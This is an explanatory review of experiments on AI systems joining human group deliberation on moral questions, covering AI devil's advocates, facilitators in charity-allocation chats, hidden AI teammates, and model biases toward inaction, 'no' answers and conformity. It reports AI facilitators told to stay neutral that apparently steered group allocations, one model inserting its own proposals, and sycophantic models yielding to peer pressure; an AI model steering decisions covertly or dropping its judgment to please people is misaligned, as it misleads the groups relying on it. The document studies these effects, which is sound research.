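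Lee and colleagues describe the groups' decisions as largely unchanged by the AI's counterarguments. The groups followed the seniors' preference about 80% of the time. Juniors were still more satisfied with both the outcomes and the process. That may be a real benefit, because people can reasonably care about having their side heard even when they lose. But it could also make a committee content with a decision that the dissent did not influence.

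The researchers expected the private channel to make juniors feel safer because the AI took responsibility for their opinions, but it had the opposite effect, as the juniors watched the seniors ignore those opinions. One senior explained, "It's an AI, so I just kind of ignored it", and another said that the words carried less weight because no person had spoken them. Juniors in these groups did write more, averaging 709 characters, but the increase was not significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

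Each AI column in the table is based on only 12 juniors, whose ratings varied widely, so the exact figures deserve little confidence. An earlier paper, *Conversational Agents as Catalysts for Critical Thinking* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2025), also found that AI counterarguments made members more satisfied, especially juniors. That study had 12 groups and nearly the same design as the counterargument half of the later experiment. The two may share participants, so the earlier result may not be independent confirmation.

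An AI can broaden a discussion even if it doesn't get anyone to speak more. *LLM-Based Bot Broadens the Range of Arguments in Online Discussions* (2025) describes a bot that added missing arguments to a discussion. The range of arguments grew even when participants knew the bot was an AI. Similarly, if an AI on an ethics panel brings up waiting time, the panel has at least heard that consideration, whatever it decides.

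### When a decision does change

Groups with an AI critic sometimes reach different decisions. In *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making* (2026), 138 groups of three had to pick the best candidate for a job, and each member had some information the others lacked. Without an AI, 32.6% of groups agreed on the right candidate. With an AI that summarised the discussion, prompted quiet members and played devil's advocate, 56.5% did, although the AI did not know who the right candidate was.

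The experimenters did not test the three activities separately, so the devil's advocacy may have contributed little. A larger experiment found no such improvement. *Bringing Everyone to the Table* (Alsobay, 2025) reports on 281 groups that chose a city for a sporting event, again with information scattered among the members. A GPT-4o facilitator got people to share more information, but neither it nor a human facilitator significantly affected the final choice.

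Even the successful result transfers poorly to moral questions. A hiring group may lack one fact, such as a candidate's hidden weakness, that every member would recognise as decisive, but moral disagreements rarely depend on such a fact.

### Sincere dissent or an assigned role

Nemeth found that an appointed critic stimulates less original thought than a sincere dissenter who uses the same words. The AI in Lee and colleagues' experiment was an appointed critic, and some participants evidently saw it that way, since they called it "the devil agent" in interviews.

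*Investigating LLM-Powered Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making*, an earlier manuscript of the study, reports that seniors noticed the AI's position shifting with the group's consensus, and that some concluded it was merely contrarian or artificial. An AI instructed to play devil's advocate has to shift this way, because if the majority moves from the first patient to the second, it must start arguing for the first. It always opposes the majority but doesn't hold one position throughout the discussion, so it is not a consistent minority in Moscovici's sense. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about what a consistent AI could do in a human group.

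If members regard the AI's dissent as an assigned role, they have good reason to ignore the fact that it disagrees and consider only its arguments. An AI that objects to every majority would object whether or not the majority was mistaken, so its objection is no evidence of a mistake. But suppose an AI objected to half of the decisions that panels later regretted and to a tenth of those they didn't. Its objection would be five times as likely for a decision the panel would regret, so members would learn something from it even before hearing the AI's arguments.

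The ally effect may carry over to an AI better. It is unclear why one ally helped Asch's students resist the majority so much. If he helped by showing that a person could contradict the group without serious consequences, an AI playing a role might help a little, though the group's tolerance of a machine is poor evidence that it would tolerate a colleague. If he helped by suggesting that another sensible observer also doubted the majority, an AI under orders to disagree should not help at all. Ballot's result shows that an AI can produce the effect, but not which explanation is right.

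People can also doubt an AI's sincerity without knowing that anyone instructed it. *More Isn't Always Better* (2026), a paper on advice from several AIs, cites research in which users treated AI agents as tools for calculation or search and drew no conclusion from the agents' agreement. People who see AI this way would probably not count it as a dissenter.

None of these experiments varied what people believed about the AI's sincerity. Nemeth's method could test whether this belief matters. Every panel would read the same objections from an AI, but the experimenters would tell some panels that they had instructed it to oppose the majority, and others that it had reached its view by assessing the case. If the second group produced more original arguments, or if more of its silent members spoke up, the AI's perceived role would explain the difference.

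Unlike a devil's advocate, an AI that reports its own assessment will often agree with the majority. The hesitant fifth member would then lose a possible ally and face one more participant who disagrees with her.

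## What happens when an AI joins a live group discussion of a moral question?

In most experiments on AI dissenters, people either discussed questions with correct answers or had no human colleagues in the chat. An ethics panel, by contrast, considers a question with no answer key, and its members spend much of the meeting responding to one another. Several recent experiments come closer to this setting by adding an AI to a live text chat among a few people about a question of value. There was little sign that the AI changed individual verdicts, but it may have moved some group decisions, and it often took up more of the conversation than the humans did.

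### Choices after talking with a hidden AI

Jin and colleagues asked 217 university students what a self-driving car should do if it could save ten pedestrians only by sacrificing its passenger. The car could swerve to save the pedestrians, stay on course to protect the passenger, or choose at random. Each student first answered alone, then had ten minutes to agree on a ranking of the options with a group, and then answered alone again.

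Thirty-one groups had three students. The other 62 had two students and an AI that posed as a third, and only about a quarter of the students realised it was an AI. In 29 of these groups the AI was supportive, using warm, inclusive language and trying to build consensus. In the other 33 it was contrarian, questioning ideas and raising alternatives. To imitate natural turn-taking, the researchers had it check the chat about every 25 seconds and reply only half the time. To stop it from dominating, they allowed it at most three turns in a row without a message from a human.

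| Group | Estimated chance that a student changed choice | 95% interval | Students' claims with a reason or qualification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three students | 17% | 7% to 34% | 76% |
| Two students, supportive AI | 21% | 9% to 43% | 86% |
| Two students, contrarian AI | 30% | 15% to 51% | 77% |

Of the 205 students whose second choice was available, 20.5% had changed their answer. This share did not differ significantly between the three kinds of group, and a student's first choice mattered more. Compared with students who had first chosen to protect the passenger, those who had chosen to swerve had about a quarter of the odds of changing, and those who had chosen randomness had nearly seven times the odds. Jin and colleagues conclude that the AI changed the process of discussion more than its outcome.

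That conclusion may be right, but the experiment was too small to establish the part about outcomes. The data are compatible with a contrarian AI cutting the odds of a change by a third or multiplying them by seven, relative to an all-human group. Students in the same group also tended to change or hold firm together, which suggests that something in the conversations influenced them even if the AI's manner did not.

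The researchers also recorded only whether a student's answer had changed, not the direction of the change, because too few students made some of the possible switches to analyse each kind separately. An AI that drew students toward swerving would look the same on this measure as one that drew equally many away from it. The supportive and contrarian instructions set the AI's manner rather than its answer to the dilemma, so there was no obvious direction in which to look for steering. Although the groups had to agree on a ranking, the reported choices are the ones students made alone afterwards, so they don't show whether the AI changed the group's conclusion.

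### Groups that shared out real money

*Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation* (Parisi, Thain and colleagues, 2026) measured what groups decided. In two studies, 879 people in groups of three helped divide $7,200 among nine charities, whose causes ranged from humanitarian aid in Sudan to ending the illegal wildlife trade. Each group held three rounds and considered three of the charities in each. Members privately divided the round's budget, chatted for five minutes, then privately divided it again. The group's decision was the average of its members' final divisions.

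The first study had 68 groups. A different AI model facilitated each round, and each model had a short instruction to help the group agree on exact percentages. The second study had 225 groups, each of which held one round without an AI and two with Gemini 2.5 Flash as facilitator. In one, it summarised members' views and pointed out where they overlapped. In the other, which Parisi and colleagues call principles-based, it looked for problems, such as one person dominating or everyone agreeing without giving reasons, and responded with a question or a prompt. They told both versions to stay neutral and introduce no ideas of their own.

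The summarising version partly follows the Habermas Machine, an AI mediator that drafts statements a divided group might accept. Michael Henry Tessler and colleagues presented it in *Science* in 2024. *The Social Blindspot in Human–AI Collaboration* (Yan, Han and colleagues, 2025) cites their work among studies linking AI mediation to greater consensus and perceived fairness. Much of the earlier research was on AI that summarised discussions afterwards or mediated between people who were not talking at the same time. Parisi and colleagues wanted to know what would happen in a short live meeting.

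Their AI facilitators did not significantly increase consensus. On a scale from 0 to 100, agreement rose by 28.9 points without an AI, 31.8 with the summarising facilitator and 26.4 with the principles-based one. The researchers describe the effects of facilitation as consistently positive, but agreement rose less with the principles-based facilitator than without an AI. The facilitators also had little room to increase agreement, because at least half of the groups without one ended in complete agreement.

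Participants had an incentive to agree, because the researchers told them that groups with more consensus would have more influence over the final payout. So a member who still privately preferred the wildlife charity could have good reason to enter the same figures as everyone else. This makes the final divisions poor evidence of what members believed, though they are still good evidence of what the groups decided.

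### Did the facilitators steer the groups?

What groups agree on can change even when their average level of agreement stays the same. Parisi and colleagues compared the amounts that each charity received and found that the Global Fund for Women's average share was 5.5 percentage points lower with the principles-based facilitator than without an AI, and 3.8 points lower with the summarising facilitator (p < 0.001).

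Three charities shared each budget, so a typical share was a third, and the larger drop would cost a charity about a sixth of its money. The effect was small in dollars. If all groups had counted equally toward the payout, the two facilitators together would have cost the fund about $65 of the $6,281 that the second study distributed. But the same shift in a city's budget would matter a good deal, and someone who looked only at the consensus scores would miss it.

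Parisi and colleagues describe this analysis as exploratory. With nine charities and two facilitators, there were 18 comparisons in which a difference could appear by chance, and they mention no correction for this. A p-value below 0.001 would still be significant after a correction, since 18 times 0.001 is 0.018, which is below the usual 0.05 threshold.

A more serious problem is that members of the same group are not independent. Each group considered each charity only once, so the comparison for the women's fund involves about 75 groups, or 225 people, per condition. When a discussion ended in full agreement, the three members' figures provide no more information than one member's. The description of the method doesn't make clear whether the significance test counted every person separately. If it did, the correct p-value could be as high as 0.06 where the reported one is 0.001.

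The comparison also uses only the amounts that people chose after the discussion. Some groups may have liked the women's fund less from the start, or considered it alongside more popular charities. Random assignment should roughly balance such differences, but with 75 groups per condition some imbalance would remain. The researchers had also recorded the amounts everyone chose before the discussion, so they could have looked for better evidence of steering by testing whether the fund's share fell more during discussions with an AI.

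A second example is weaker. Groups with Gemini in the first study gave more to the International Fund for Animal Welfare than groups without an AI. But every round in that study had an AI, so the groups without one must come from the other study.

### How a neutral facilitator could move a decision

Parisi and colleagues suggest that the facilitators steered groups by repeating what members had said. Restating an unusual proposal makes it more prominent and may also make it seem more legitimate.

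One of their transcripts shows how this might happen. Three people were dividing money between two animal charities and one that houses orphans. One had given the orphans 20%, and another had given them nothing but was willing to change. Gemini restated both proposals, and the first person offered to drop the orphans' share. Gemini then asked whether the group would be comfortable with 50% for each animal charity and nothing for the orphans, and it kept asking until all three had said yes. It also invited anyone to argue for a small symbolic amount for the orphans, but nobody did. All three had preferred animals from the start, so they might well have reached this result without Gemini.

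In another transcript, GPT-5 mini went further by offering three divisions before anyone had stated a view and labelling one of them "urgent need". Two participants later answered by naming one of its options. The instructions in the first study did not forbid such suggestions, and a facilitator that makes them is also acting as an advisor.

Repetition is a less convincing explanation of why the women's fund lost money. It should affect groups most when the AI's main job is to restate proposals, yet the fund lost more with the principles-based facilitator, which mostly asked questions. Requests for reasons may put a charity at a disadvantage if its work is hard to describe concretely. In a group without an AI, one participant objected that the women's charity was "too vague" and asked what the money would pay for. If a facilitator prompted more groups to ask that question, the fund could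 lose money without the AI ever mentioning it. This is only a guess, but experimenters could test it by giving some groups a more specific description of the fund's work.

An AI facilitator on the ethics panel might give one side an advantage by asking each member to justify their choice, even though the request seems fair to everyone. A member who favours the first patient can cite a survival rate, while a member who favours the second has to explain why waiting matters, which is harder to do in two sentences. A human chair who asked the same question would have the same effect. The study by Parisi and colleagues had no human facilitators, so its results can't show whether an AI steers groups more than a person in that role would.

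### An AI that seeks common ground

A facilitator's task can also influence whether members move toward the majority. In *Consensus or Diversity?*, Xia, Wang and colleagues compared two kinds of AI facilitator in discussions of Dutch climate policy. Sixteen master's students in four groups discussed two proposals: requiring homeowners to make their buildings more energy-efficient, and expanding wind power in the North Sea. Each discussion lasted 15 minutes and paused five times for a message from the AI.

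In one version, the AI summarised the discussion, identified common ground and suggested a compromise. In the other, it added a missing perspective. The researchers had used a survey of more than 12,000 people to build profiles of typical Dutch opinions. The AI picked a profile that nobody in the chat resembled, introduced it to the group, and presented evidence for the likely objections of someone with that profile. It kept track of what it had raised so that it could bring up something new each time.

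When the AI voiced missing views rather than looking for common ground, fewer students moved further in the direction their group already leaned, and more kept their original position. The number who moved against the group's lean did not differ significantly, so the missing views seem to have helped students keep their positions rather than persuaded them to change.

Persuasive-arguments theory would predict this pattern, since the AI supplied arguments that the group lacked. But four groups are very few, and every discussion included one of the two AI versions. Xia and colleagues conclude that voicing missing views reduced polarization and that seeking common ground risked increasing it. Their design can't separate these two claims, because either effect alone would produce the same difference between the versions. Discussions without an AI would have shown which version changed how polarized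 the students became.

### The reasons people give

An AI might improve a panel's case for its verdict without changing the verdict. The best evidence for this is in the last column of the table above. Jin and colleagues had two coders check whether each of the students' claims came with a reason, a qualification, both or neither. Students with a supportive AI backed or qualified 86% of their claims, compared with 76% in all-human groups.

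The difference is only just significant (p = 0.028), and the researchers also compared the contrarian AI with the all-human groups. Correcting for both comparisons would raise the p-value to about 0.056. The coding also credits any claim that comes with a reason, even a bad one. When students explained their final choices in writing, those who had worked with a supportive AI did not combine significantly more moral considerations than the others. The AI may have encouraged them to explain themselves to the group without giving them a richer understanding of the problem.

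Jin and colleagues' figures suggest that the contrarian AI slightly narrowed the range of moral considerations that students raised, although the paper also credits it with modestly broadening that range. In every condition, students used far more words about care, such as references to harm and suffering, than about fairness, loyalty, authority or sanctity. Care language was almost unchanged, at 8.3% of words with the contrarian AI and 7.8% in all-human groups. The clearest change was that students used about a quarter fewer words about authority, which left the discussion slightly more concentrated on care.

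Groups with either kind of AI drifted 27% to 36% less from their moral themes between the first and second halves of the discussion. The researchers present this as better focus, but it could equally mean that the groups explored less, and they acknowledge that low drift may be a sign of premature agreement. If an AI kept the ethics panel on survival rates for an hour, the panel would score as highly focused. The measure also appears to cover the whole transcript, so part of the stability may come from the AI's own messages.

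The charity experiment offers another test, since its principles-based facilitator was supposed to draw out reasons. It identified hasty or unexplained agreement 636 times, and usually responded by checking whether the group really agreed. Yet participants used words such as "because", "therefore" and "think" an average of 2.7 times each, compared with 2.8 without an AI. Counting words is a crude way to measure reasoning, and five minutes is not long. Still, asking for reasons evidently doesn't guarantee that people will give more of them.

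The AI's manner seems to affect how good a discussion looks to outsiders. Yan and colleagues put 905 people into groups of three, some of which included one or two concealed AI teammates. The groups worked on a survival problem, a creative writing task or an ethical dilemma about a self-driving car. Outside raters rated the discussions higher when the AI was supportive and lower when it was contrarian. These results combine all three tasks, so the effect on the ethical discussions alone may have been larger or smaller. The participants may also overlap with those in Jin and colleagues' experiment, which used a very similar setup, so the two findings about supportive AI may not be independent.

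### How the humans treat one another

Adding an AI to a meeting also changes what the other members have time to say and whom they answer. Nia Nixon and colleagues at the University of California, Irvine, studied this in *The Social Cost of an AI Teammate* (July 2026). According to SmarterArticles' *The Loudest Voice in the Room* (2026), about 80 undergraduates in 33 teams had 18 minutes to decide whether to send rescuers up a mountain in a gathering storm to save a stranded climber. Halfway through, they learned that he had ignored weather warnings and not registered his route, which made the question partly about what rescuers owe someone who has been reckless.

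Seventeen teams had three students each. The other 16 had two students and an AI called Clever Lamarr, which ran on Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite and was told to act like a teammate rather than an assistant. The researchers analysed how each message related to the speaker's earlier messages and to everyone else's.

The AI talked the most in all 16 of its teams, but it contributed less new information than the students did and put less meaning into each message. The students took up its contributions about as much as each other's. But they were less responsive than students in all-human teams (an average score of 0.065 compared with 0.098), and others picked up less of what they said (0.068 compared with 0.099). They also reported a weaker sense of belonging and less equal status, although the difference in belonging was only borderline significant after correction for multiple tests.

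SmarterArticles describes this as people crowded out by a machine. The experiment is compatible with that description, but it compared teams of two students and an AI with teams of three students, so each student in an AI team had only one fellow student to respond to instead of two. If the responsiveness score adds up responses to fellow students, it would fall by about half even if the AI did no harm. It actually fell by about a third. If the score is an average per teammate, the smaller number of humans explains much less of the fall.

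Students in the AI teams also participated less. SmarterArticles treats this as evidence against an explanation based on team size, because with only two students in a team, each should have had more to say. That reasoning works if participation means the number of messages, but if it is measured relative to the team's average, one very talkative member automatically lowers everyone else's score.

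The charity experiment provides a cleaner comparison because the same three people met with and without an AI. They sent an average of 15.0 messages in rounds without one and 14.0 with either facilitator, a difference that could be due to chance. Their total word count fell by less than 5%. So an AI can join a conversation without greatly reducing how much people say, at least when the conversation lasts five minutes and the AI is instructed to speak rarely.

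Even so, these facilitators wrote a lot. The summarising version wrote 186 words per round, while the three humans together wrote 128. In the first study, which gave the AI no instructions on how to facilitate, GPT-5 mini wrote nearly six times as much as the three humans combined.

Graffius (2026) argues in *A Critical Analysis of "The Social Cost of an AI Teammate"* that Nixon's team measured the harm done by one talkative, uninformative AI rather than by AI teammates in general. The model was weak even for its time, and the researchers limited each of its messages to a few dozen words (about 50 tokens). They also didn't vary how much it talked. Students felt less valued in teams where the AI took up more of the conversation (r = −0.52), but with 16 teams the true correlation could be anywhere from almost zero to about −0.8. Causation could also run the other way, since an AI may fill more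 of the chat when two students have little to say to each other.

Nixon and colleagues found no sign that the gap between AI teams and all-human teams grew during the session, and concluded that the AI teams' disadvantage was immediate. However, a study of this size could easily miss a gradual change. Graffius adds that students may have recognised the AI's wordy style early and adjusted to it. *Out of sync* (2026) could reveal more about adjustment because it followed 17 student teams that worked with the same AI teammate for five weeks. Nine teams had a version that asked what-if questions when people agreed too quickly, and eight had a supportive version. But every team had an AI, so comparing them can show the effect of its manner but not of its presence.

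An AI's manner can affect how safe people feel in a group. In Yan and colleagues' experiment, contrarian AI teammates reduced psychological safety, the sense that one can speak up without being punished or embarrassed, while supportive ones left it unchanged. The participants did not know that any teammate was an AI, so they were probably reacting as they would to a disagreeable person. In Lee and colleagues' study, junior members knew the critic was an AI, and it phrased its objections gently. It did not make them feel much less safe. Either its politeness or the fact that they knew it was an AI might explain the difference.

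An AI may also influence how people talk to each other when they are not addressing it. *Cognitive Spillover in Human-AI Teams* (2024) reports two randomised experiments in which exposure to an AI changed the human members' shared language, shared attention and cohesion.

### Feeling included

Participants in the charity experiment generally preferred rounds with an AI facilitator to rounds without one, and 196 of their comments praised the AI for making the discussion inclusive. Parisi and colleagues call this an illusion of inclusion because, by their measure, participation was no more equal with an AI. The variance in how many messages each member sent was 2.2 without an AI, 2.4 with the summarising facilitator and 2.1 with the principles-based one.

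That may be too harsh. A quiet member can reasonably feel included when someone acknowledges her point and repeats it accurately, even if she doesn't speak more often. Equal numbers of messages are also a poor standard for a fair discussion, since one member may have less to add.

But participants' own ratings raise another doubt. Right after each round, they rated how heard and understood they had felt on a scale from 1 to 5. The average was 4.5 without an AI and 4.4 with either facilitator. Participants therefore reported feeling more included with a facilitator only when they explained their preferences at the end. They may have given inclusion as a plausible reason for liking the facilitator when they liked it for other reasons, such as its tidy summaries.

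In the first study, participants liked Claude 4.5 Haiku least of the three models. But it wrote the fewest words, and the humans talked slightly more and felt slightly more heard when it was present (4.3, versus 4.1 for each of the others). Parisi and colleagues did not test the difference in feeling heard, though it fits Nixon's correlation between a talkative AI and students who felt less valued. A company that chose its facilitator by user preference might end up with the one that left users the least room to talk.

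Parisi and colleagues also warn that people reported more trust in the process under the same conditions where the AI steered the outcome. This would be worrying, since members who trust a facilitator have less reason to check what it does. But none of the listed survey questions was about trust. The claim seems to rest on participants' preference for facilitated rounds, and someone can prefer a meeting with a good note-taker without trusting the note-taker's influence on the decision.

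If members start to treat one another differently, their conclusions could eventually change too. In the averaging models, people who give less weight to their colleagues and the same weight to the AI end up closer to the AI's position. The fifth member of the ethics panel also needs her colleagues to respond to her case for the second patient. If they answer the AI's latest message instead, she may lose the argument even though no one disagreed with her.

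## Which way does the AI push, and is it the same in every group?

People's leanings differ and partly cancel out across many panels, but a single language model can advise thousands of panels in the same week. Even a small influence on each discussion could matter a great deal if it is in the same direction everywhere.

### A hundred committees and one advisor

Suppose a hundred hospital panels face similar cases, and each has a one-in-ten chance of reaching a verdict its own members would reject if they thought about it for longer. If the panels err independently, about ten go wrong in each round of cases, and more than 20 go wrong less than once in a thousand rounds. If all hundred instead follow the same AI, which also errs one time in ten, the average is still ten bad verdicts per round, but they all come from the one round in ten, on average, when every panel errs. Appealing to a neighbouring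 hospital's panel in such a round would be useless, because that panel has made the same mistake.

Real panels would follow an AI only partly, but majority voting can magnify a small push. If an AI made each member of a closely divided five-person panel ten percentage points more likely to favour the first patient, up to about 18 more panels in a hundred would choose him. No panel could detect the AI's influence from its own vote.

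All this assumes the AI gives every panel the same advice. ChatGPT's contradictory answers to the trolley problem in 2022 would have pushed some panels toward the sacrifice and others away from it.

### Inaction and the word "no"

The best-known bias in current research is toward inaction. Vanessa Cheung, Maximilian Maier and Falk Lieder gave 13 moral dilemmas to 285 Americans and four models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5. The models endorsed inaction more often than people did, whether or not acting would have broken a moral rule, according to *New research reveals hidden biases in AI’s moral advice* (Dolan, 2025). When a second study reworded the dilemmas without changing their logic, most models leaned toward answering "no", so the wording could reverse their advice. *Large language models amplify human biases in moral decision-making*, the researchers' own summary, reports the same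 two biases on everyday dilemmas from Reddit. The biases probably come from the training that turns a model into a chatbot, since a version of Llama 3.1 without that training didn't show them.

An AI with a bias toward inaction pushes each panel toward its default. For example, the AI favours the second patient if the treatment will go to that patient unless the panel intervenes, but favours the first if the hospital has already scheduled him. Across a hundred panels, these pushes would add up if every hospital had the same default, such as a waiting list, and would partly cancel out if the defaults differed.

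*OMIT the Action* (Lee, Song and colleagues, 2026) measured this bias with 218 pairs of scenarios. In one pair, a driver has hit a deer, which is suffering on the road. In the first version, a friend will kill it painlessly only if the driver asks him to. In the second, the friend will kill it unless the driver stops him. A model that favours ending the deer's suffering should say "yes" to asking the friend and "no" to stopping him. If a model says "no" to both, the outcome it chooses depends on which one happens by default.

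| Model | Inaction both times | Action both times | Same outcome both times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 55% | 1% | 44% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 30% | 5% | 66% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 49% | 5% | 46% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 11% | 5% | 84% |
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 27% | 8% | 64% |
| Qwen 3.5 27B | 17% | 1% | 82% |
| GPT-4o mini | 45% | 2% | 53% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 6% | 23% | 71% |

The gap between the first two columns is the best guide to a model's lean, because a model that chose at random would choose inaction both times in 25% of pairs and action both times in another 25%. Seven of the eight models lean toward inaction, and the larger model in each family does so less. Gemini 2.0 Flash leans toward action, so different AIs could push two panels in opposite directions.

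The researchers kept only scenarios that divided a set of AI personas, each representing a different ethical theory. The average rate of double inaction was 30% on these scenarios and 17% on random samples from the full collection. Ethics committees mostly see contested cases, so the higher figure may be more relevant to them. Asking a model to state a moral principle before answering reduced the bias on average, while asking it to argue against its own first answer increased it.

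In all of these pairs, however, inaction meant answering "no", so the results can't distinguish a preference for inaction from a preference for the word "no". Other research suggests that the word matters. *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) found that replacing neutral A and B options with "yes" and "no" in English raised the number of negative answers by 31% to 203%, depending on the model.

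In *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, Huang (2026) separated several such effects in 1.35 million trials with ten models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Huang asked whether the models approved of an action and whether they opposed it, reversed the printed order of the answers, and replaced "yes" and "no" with neutral labels. On a scale from −1 to 1, where −1 is the strongest possible pull toward "no", Claude Sonnet 4.5 without extended reasoning scored −0.91. The word "no" accounted for −0.70 and its position in the printed order for −0.21. With neutral labels, the model showed no clear tendency to reject what the question proposed.

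GPT-5.6 Luna had nearly the opposite problem. It looked almost unbiased when the answers were "yes" and "no", but with neutral labels and its reasoning turned off, it had a pull of 0.42 toward affirming whatever the question proposed. Several other recent models had the same tendency, but weaker. If a panel asks "Do you approve of treating the first patient?", one model might therefore push it toward refusal and another toward approval, for reasons that have little to do with the patients.

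An AI participant that discusses a case in full sentences is likely to have a steadier position than yes-or-no tests suggest, and its position may be much like that of competing models. Huang's models gave fairly stable judgments when they rated each option on a scale, and the decisions they wrote in their own words usually matched those ratings (a median correlation of 0.87). The models also broadly agreed on which dilemmas most favoured the greater good over a moral rule. Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found that models' answers changed when the labels "Case 1" and "Case 2" became "(A)" and "(B)", but their conclusion that earlier findings about models' moral judgments were invalid now looks too sweeping.

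### Are the models utilitarian?

Pfeffer, Krügel and Uhl (2025), in *Does a Smarter ChatGPT Become More Utilitarian?*, put the switch and bridge dilemmas 1,000 times each to two models that OpenAI released in 2024. GPT-4o's answers favored pulling the lever 41.5% of the time, compared with 99.2% for o1-mini, which reasons before it answers. Approval of pushing the man was zero for GPT-4o and 40.1% for o1-mini, although a third of o1-mini's responses to that dilemma were refusals.

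Each dilemma had only one wording, and "yes" was both the utilitarian answer and the one that called for action. A model that had merely lost an aversion to saying "yes", or to recommending action, would have produced a similar rise. Whatever the cause, the change in advice was large and took only a few months. A hospital that updated its AI might get different advice on the same case, and so would every other hospital with the same supplier.

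A hospital could also ask several AIs to discuss a case before they advise the panel. Keshmirian and colleagues had six models rate how acceptable it was to break a moral rule for the greater good, both alone and after up to six rounds of discussion among two or three copies of the same model. In dilemmas that involved harming someone directly, such as by pushing them, discussion raised the odds of a higher rating by about 80%. It made no significant difference when the harm was indirect, as with the switch. GPT-4.1 showed the shift only in groups of three.

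Human groups that make a similar shift seem to do so because they become more sensitive to outcomes. The models instead gave moral rules less weight, or became more impartial between strangers and people close to them. An ethics panel that expected a group of AIs to give a less extreme recommendation than a single AI might therefore get a more extreme one.

These findings show no single direction. In trolley problems, the utilitarian option is to act, so a bias toward inaction makes a model look deontological. In a case where doing nothing breaks a moral rule but helps more people, the same bias makes it look utilitarian. So someone who knew only that a model was "utilitarian" could not predict which way it would push the panel.

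The direction of the AI's push may also affect whether its influence extends to people's views on policy. In *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality*, a model set up to reason deontologically made people more likely to reject new policies, apparently by making them more reluctant to risk a moral wrong. A utilitarian model strengthened people's utilitarian inclinations but didn't systematically change their views on the policies. The evidence that reluctance explains the deontological model's effect comes from a mediation analysis, which estimates how much of an effect passes through an intermediate variable but can't rule out other causes.

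### An AI that gives way

An AI's lean toward one side has less effect if the AI abandons it when someone objects. A lone dissenter needs to be consistent to sway a group, and sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, would make an AI less consistent.

Whether a model changes its answer seems to depend on who objects. *Do Social Influence Pressures Move LLM Agents?* (2026) tested AI agents on accounting estimates. When a chief financial officer pushed for the figure that management wanted, the GPT-6 models and the larger Claude models never lowered their estimates. But a challenge from a peer changed estimates in at least some trials in 11 of the 12 configurations tested. The agents resisted pressure from people with a stake in the outcome more than pressure from others. Most members of an ethics panel have no stake, so their objections might change an AI's judgment even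 without new reasons.

An AI may also go along with the majority. Rajasekaran and Vasileiou (2026), in *A Quantitative Approach to Asch Conformity in Frontier Large Language Models*, asked six recent models to fill in a missing word 100 times per sentence, and then to choose between two candidate words. They then had each model choose again after telling it that other participants had all picked the word it had chosen less often.

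If the model had sometimes used the other word itself, one other participant raised its choice of that word by 22 percentage points, and ten raised it by 49. With ten participants, the model shifted about 30 points toward a word it had never used but that meant nearly the same thing. It barely shifted toward a word with a quite different meaning. Adding participants beyond five made little difference. With ten others, the shift toward words the model had used itself ranged from 33 points for Claude Opus 5.5 to 73 for Gemini 3.8 Flash.

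These models conformed most when the majority's answer was plausible. Their task, filling in blanks, has no moral content, but contested moral cases also have several plausible answers, so the result is discouraging for anyone who wants an AI to dissent.

De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, did use questions of value. They showed AI agents the opinions of everyone else in a group and asked which of two positions they supported, for nine models and 100 pairs of positions. One formula fitted nearly all the results:

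P(m) = ½ {tanh[β(m + h)] + 1}

P is the chance that an agent supports the first position. The group's balance, m, runs from −1, when everyone supports the second position, to 1, when everyone supports the first. h is the agent's own bias toward the first position, and β is how strongly the agent follows the majority. The function tanh is an S-shaped curve between −1 and 1.

For example, if β = 2, h = 0.2 and the first position is to treat the first patient, the AI favours that patient 69% of the time when the others are evenly split. When a five-member panel favours the second patient three to two, m is −0.2, which exactly cancels the bias, so the AI supports each patient half the time. If all five favour the second patient, the AI supports the first only 4% of the time. Such an AI would have an effect in divided groups and would almost never be the only dissenter.

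The same formula predicts that a whole group of AIs can settle on a position that its members wouldn't reach from an even split. With Gemma 3 27B, this was possible for more than 60% of the pairs. De Marzo and colleagues also added stubborn agents that never changed their answer. In one example, 35 of them reversed the position of a group of 50, and the change was permanent even though the researchers later removed them. The paper describes such minorities as small, but they made up 41% of the enlarged group. The AIs saw only a list of opinions, so the experiment doesn't show whether an AI would resist the majority better after hearing it make a weak argument.

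Like Asch's students, an AI seems less likely to conform when it has an ally. In *Beyond Sycophancy* (2026), a study of moral dilemmas, four models abandoned their first choice less often when the other agents were divided than when they were unanimous. The status of the other members also matters. *Artificial intelligence agents spontaneously conform to the majority opinion* (Dolan, 2026) describes a study in which models conformed to wrong answers more when the others were presented as scientists or judges than as children or chatbots. Such models would presumably be less likely to contradict a panel of senior doctors.

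It is less clear that these models conform in order to be accepted. *Large Language Models Exhibit Normative Conformity* (2026) points out that tests with correct answers tend to treat conformity as a way of combining information. Since a model may be wrong, it is reasonable for it to give some weight to the views of five doctors. Whatever the reason for conforming, an AI that follows each panel's majority would leave the differences among a hundred panels in place and make each panel more confident.

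### A comparison with human deliberation

An AI can push every group in the same direction without distorting their judgment. If it tells a hundred panels about a serious side effect that none of them had considered, they should all shift the same way.

*DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) uses deliberative polls as a standard that doesn't require anyone to know the right answer. In these polls, a representative sample of citizens states its views, reads balanced briefing materials, discusses the issues in small groups, questions experts, and then states its views again. The researchers took 65 policy proposals from four such polls in the United States and had 4,088 Americans each talk to one of six models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Grok 4. Three quarters of the participants discussed the proposals, and the rest talked about travel.

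Proposals that had gained support in the polls also tended to gain support after people discussed them with an AI. The association was significant for questions about national politics (p = 0.02) and about how chatbots should behave (p = 0.01), but the researchers found none among people who had talked about travel. This is good evidence against assuming that AI influence is mostly manipulation, since briefings and discussion with other citizens moved opinion in broadly the same way.

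This association doesn't show that the AI added no push of its own, because it would remain even if the models had also nudged every proposal a little further in one direction. Of the 65 proposals, 34 concerned chatbots, a subject on which a chatbot's advice is hardly neutral. None of the proposals was the kind of dilemma an ethics panel faces, although many policy questions have a moral side.

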